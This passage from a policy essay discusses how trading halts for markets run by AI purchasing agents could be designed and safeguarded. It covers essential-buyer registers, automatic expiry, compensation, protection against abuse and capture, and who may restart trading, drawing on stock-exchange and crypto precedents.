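A test modelled on a reopening auction might work better in that case. An organiser could collect the agents' requests to switch without carrying them out, and tell each retailer how many households had chosen it. A retailer with 300,000 requests and energy for 100,000 could then raise its price or set a limit, and the agents could choose again before any switch became binding. This would need a common organiser, and nobody has tried it for household contracts.

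### What must keep running

Some trade has to continue even during a halt, but an order for servers doesn't show whether it is part of that trade. The same 20 machines might replace a hospital's failed storage or expand a video game company's data centre, and only the buyer knows which.

Buyers and marketplaces both gain from claiming that an order is essential, so neither should decide alone. A government that writes the list of essential orders will have to settle awkward cases in a hurry. American states drew up lists of essential businesses in March 2020 and disagreed about cases such as gun shops.

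A workable compromise would be to register buyers before any crisis, as Britain does for electricity shortages by letting sites such as hospitals apply for protection from planned power cuts. Each registered buyer could have a spending limit for use during a halt, and an auditor could check the orders afterwards. A hospital that normally spends £50,000 a day through agents might get a limit of £60,000. A person would have to approve the £160,000 server order, which is reasonable for a purchase of that size. A small clinic that had never heard of the register would lose out, so buyers would also need a quick way to ask for an exception.

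### How the power could go wrong

A halt authority will sometimes stop trading by mistake, and automatic expiry limits the damage. The SEC, for example, can suspend trading in a single security for at most ten days. But temporary measures can be renewed repeatedly. The 2010 rules on cancelled trades began as a pilot due to end that December, and the exchanges kept extending it until they made it permanent in 2022. For agents, a first halt could expire after ten minutes unless a second group approves an extension.

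Compensation is a less settled safeguard. Binance compensated customers after the October 2025 crash, while American law shields exchanges from many compensation claims. An authority might hesitate in a real crisis if it had to pay for every mistake, but it would have little reason to be careful if it never paid. A fund that covered direct costs, such as spoiled goods, but not lost profits might reduce both problems, though nobody has set one up for agent trade.

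A government might use a safety halt to stop a critic's fundraising or a foreign competitor's sales. The best protection is a narrow order that names the goods, the venues and the end time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares measures including the AI Kill Switch Act, which separates four kinds of stop. The closest to a narrow order is the suspension of one identified pattern of use. Publishing the reasons for a halt also helps. American exchanges already have to tell the SEC why they suspend a share, and during a reopening the public can see the reference price, its limits and the number of extensions. Courts can review an order, but Britain's challenge to the EU's short-selling power took well over a year, so review would do more to prevent misuse of future ten-minute halts than to correct the current one.

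Capture by a dominant firm is harder to prevent, because someone must have the power to halt trading. The UTP Plan, which governs Nasdaq-listed shares, gives that power to a single exchange, the primary one. This works partly because the exchange must stop its own trading too, so it gains little from a false alarm. A large marketplace that could close its rivals and stay open might gain from one. It is also risky to let an interested party choose the terms, as when a vote by Hyperliquid's validators left their own exchange's fund with a profit.

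An attacker could steal the power to halt trading or trick its holder into using it. Requiring several signatures, as Arbitrum's council does, guards against theft but not against trickery. In 2010 one firm warned the SEC that a trader could deliberately cause a bad price in one more stock so that a disruption would fall into the category with wider limits. The equivalent for agents is the Sybil attack described earlier, in which a seller sends invented shoppers to a rival's site. Registering agents would make this attack harder, and a halt that also covered the attacker would remove the motive. Neither defence has a track record in agent markets.

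People also reasonably fear being unable to sell in a crash. Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for four days after the crash of October 1987, and the main index fell by a third on the day it reopened. Allowing only sales doesn't solve this, because sellers need buyers. When the broker Robinhood let customers sell GameStop shares but not buy them on 28 January 2021, the price fell 44% in a day, though the restriction was probably not the only cause. Robinhood said it restricted buying because its clearing house demanded deposits, but many customers suspected it of protecting hedge funds. Price bands, which let people trade within limits, are a better-tested protection, and a reopening auction gives everyone who must sell the same price.

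A separate body could decide when trading restarts, so that whoever ordered a halt could not prolong it for their own benefit. In stock markets, the primary exchange both pauses a share and reopens it. Arbitrum came closer to separating these powers in April 2026, when its council froze the stolen ether in an address that only a vote of token holders could unlock. However, two bodies can disagree, and a market cannot stay shut while they argue. The rules would have to say what happens in a deadlock, and for most trade the safer default is that the halt expires.
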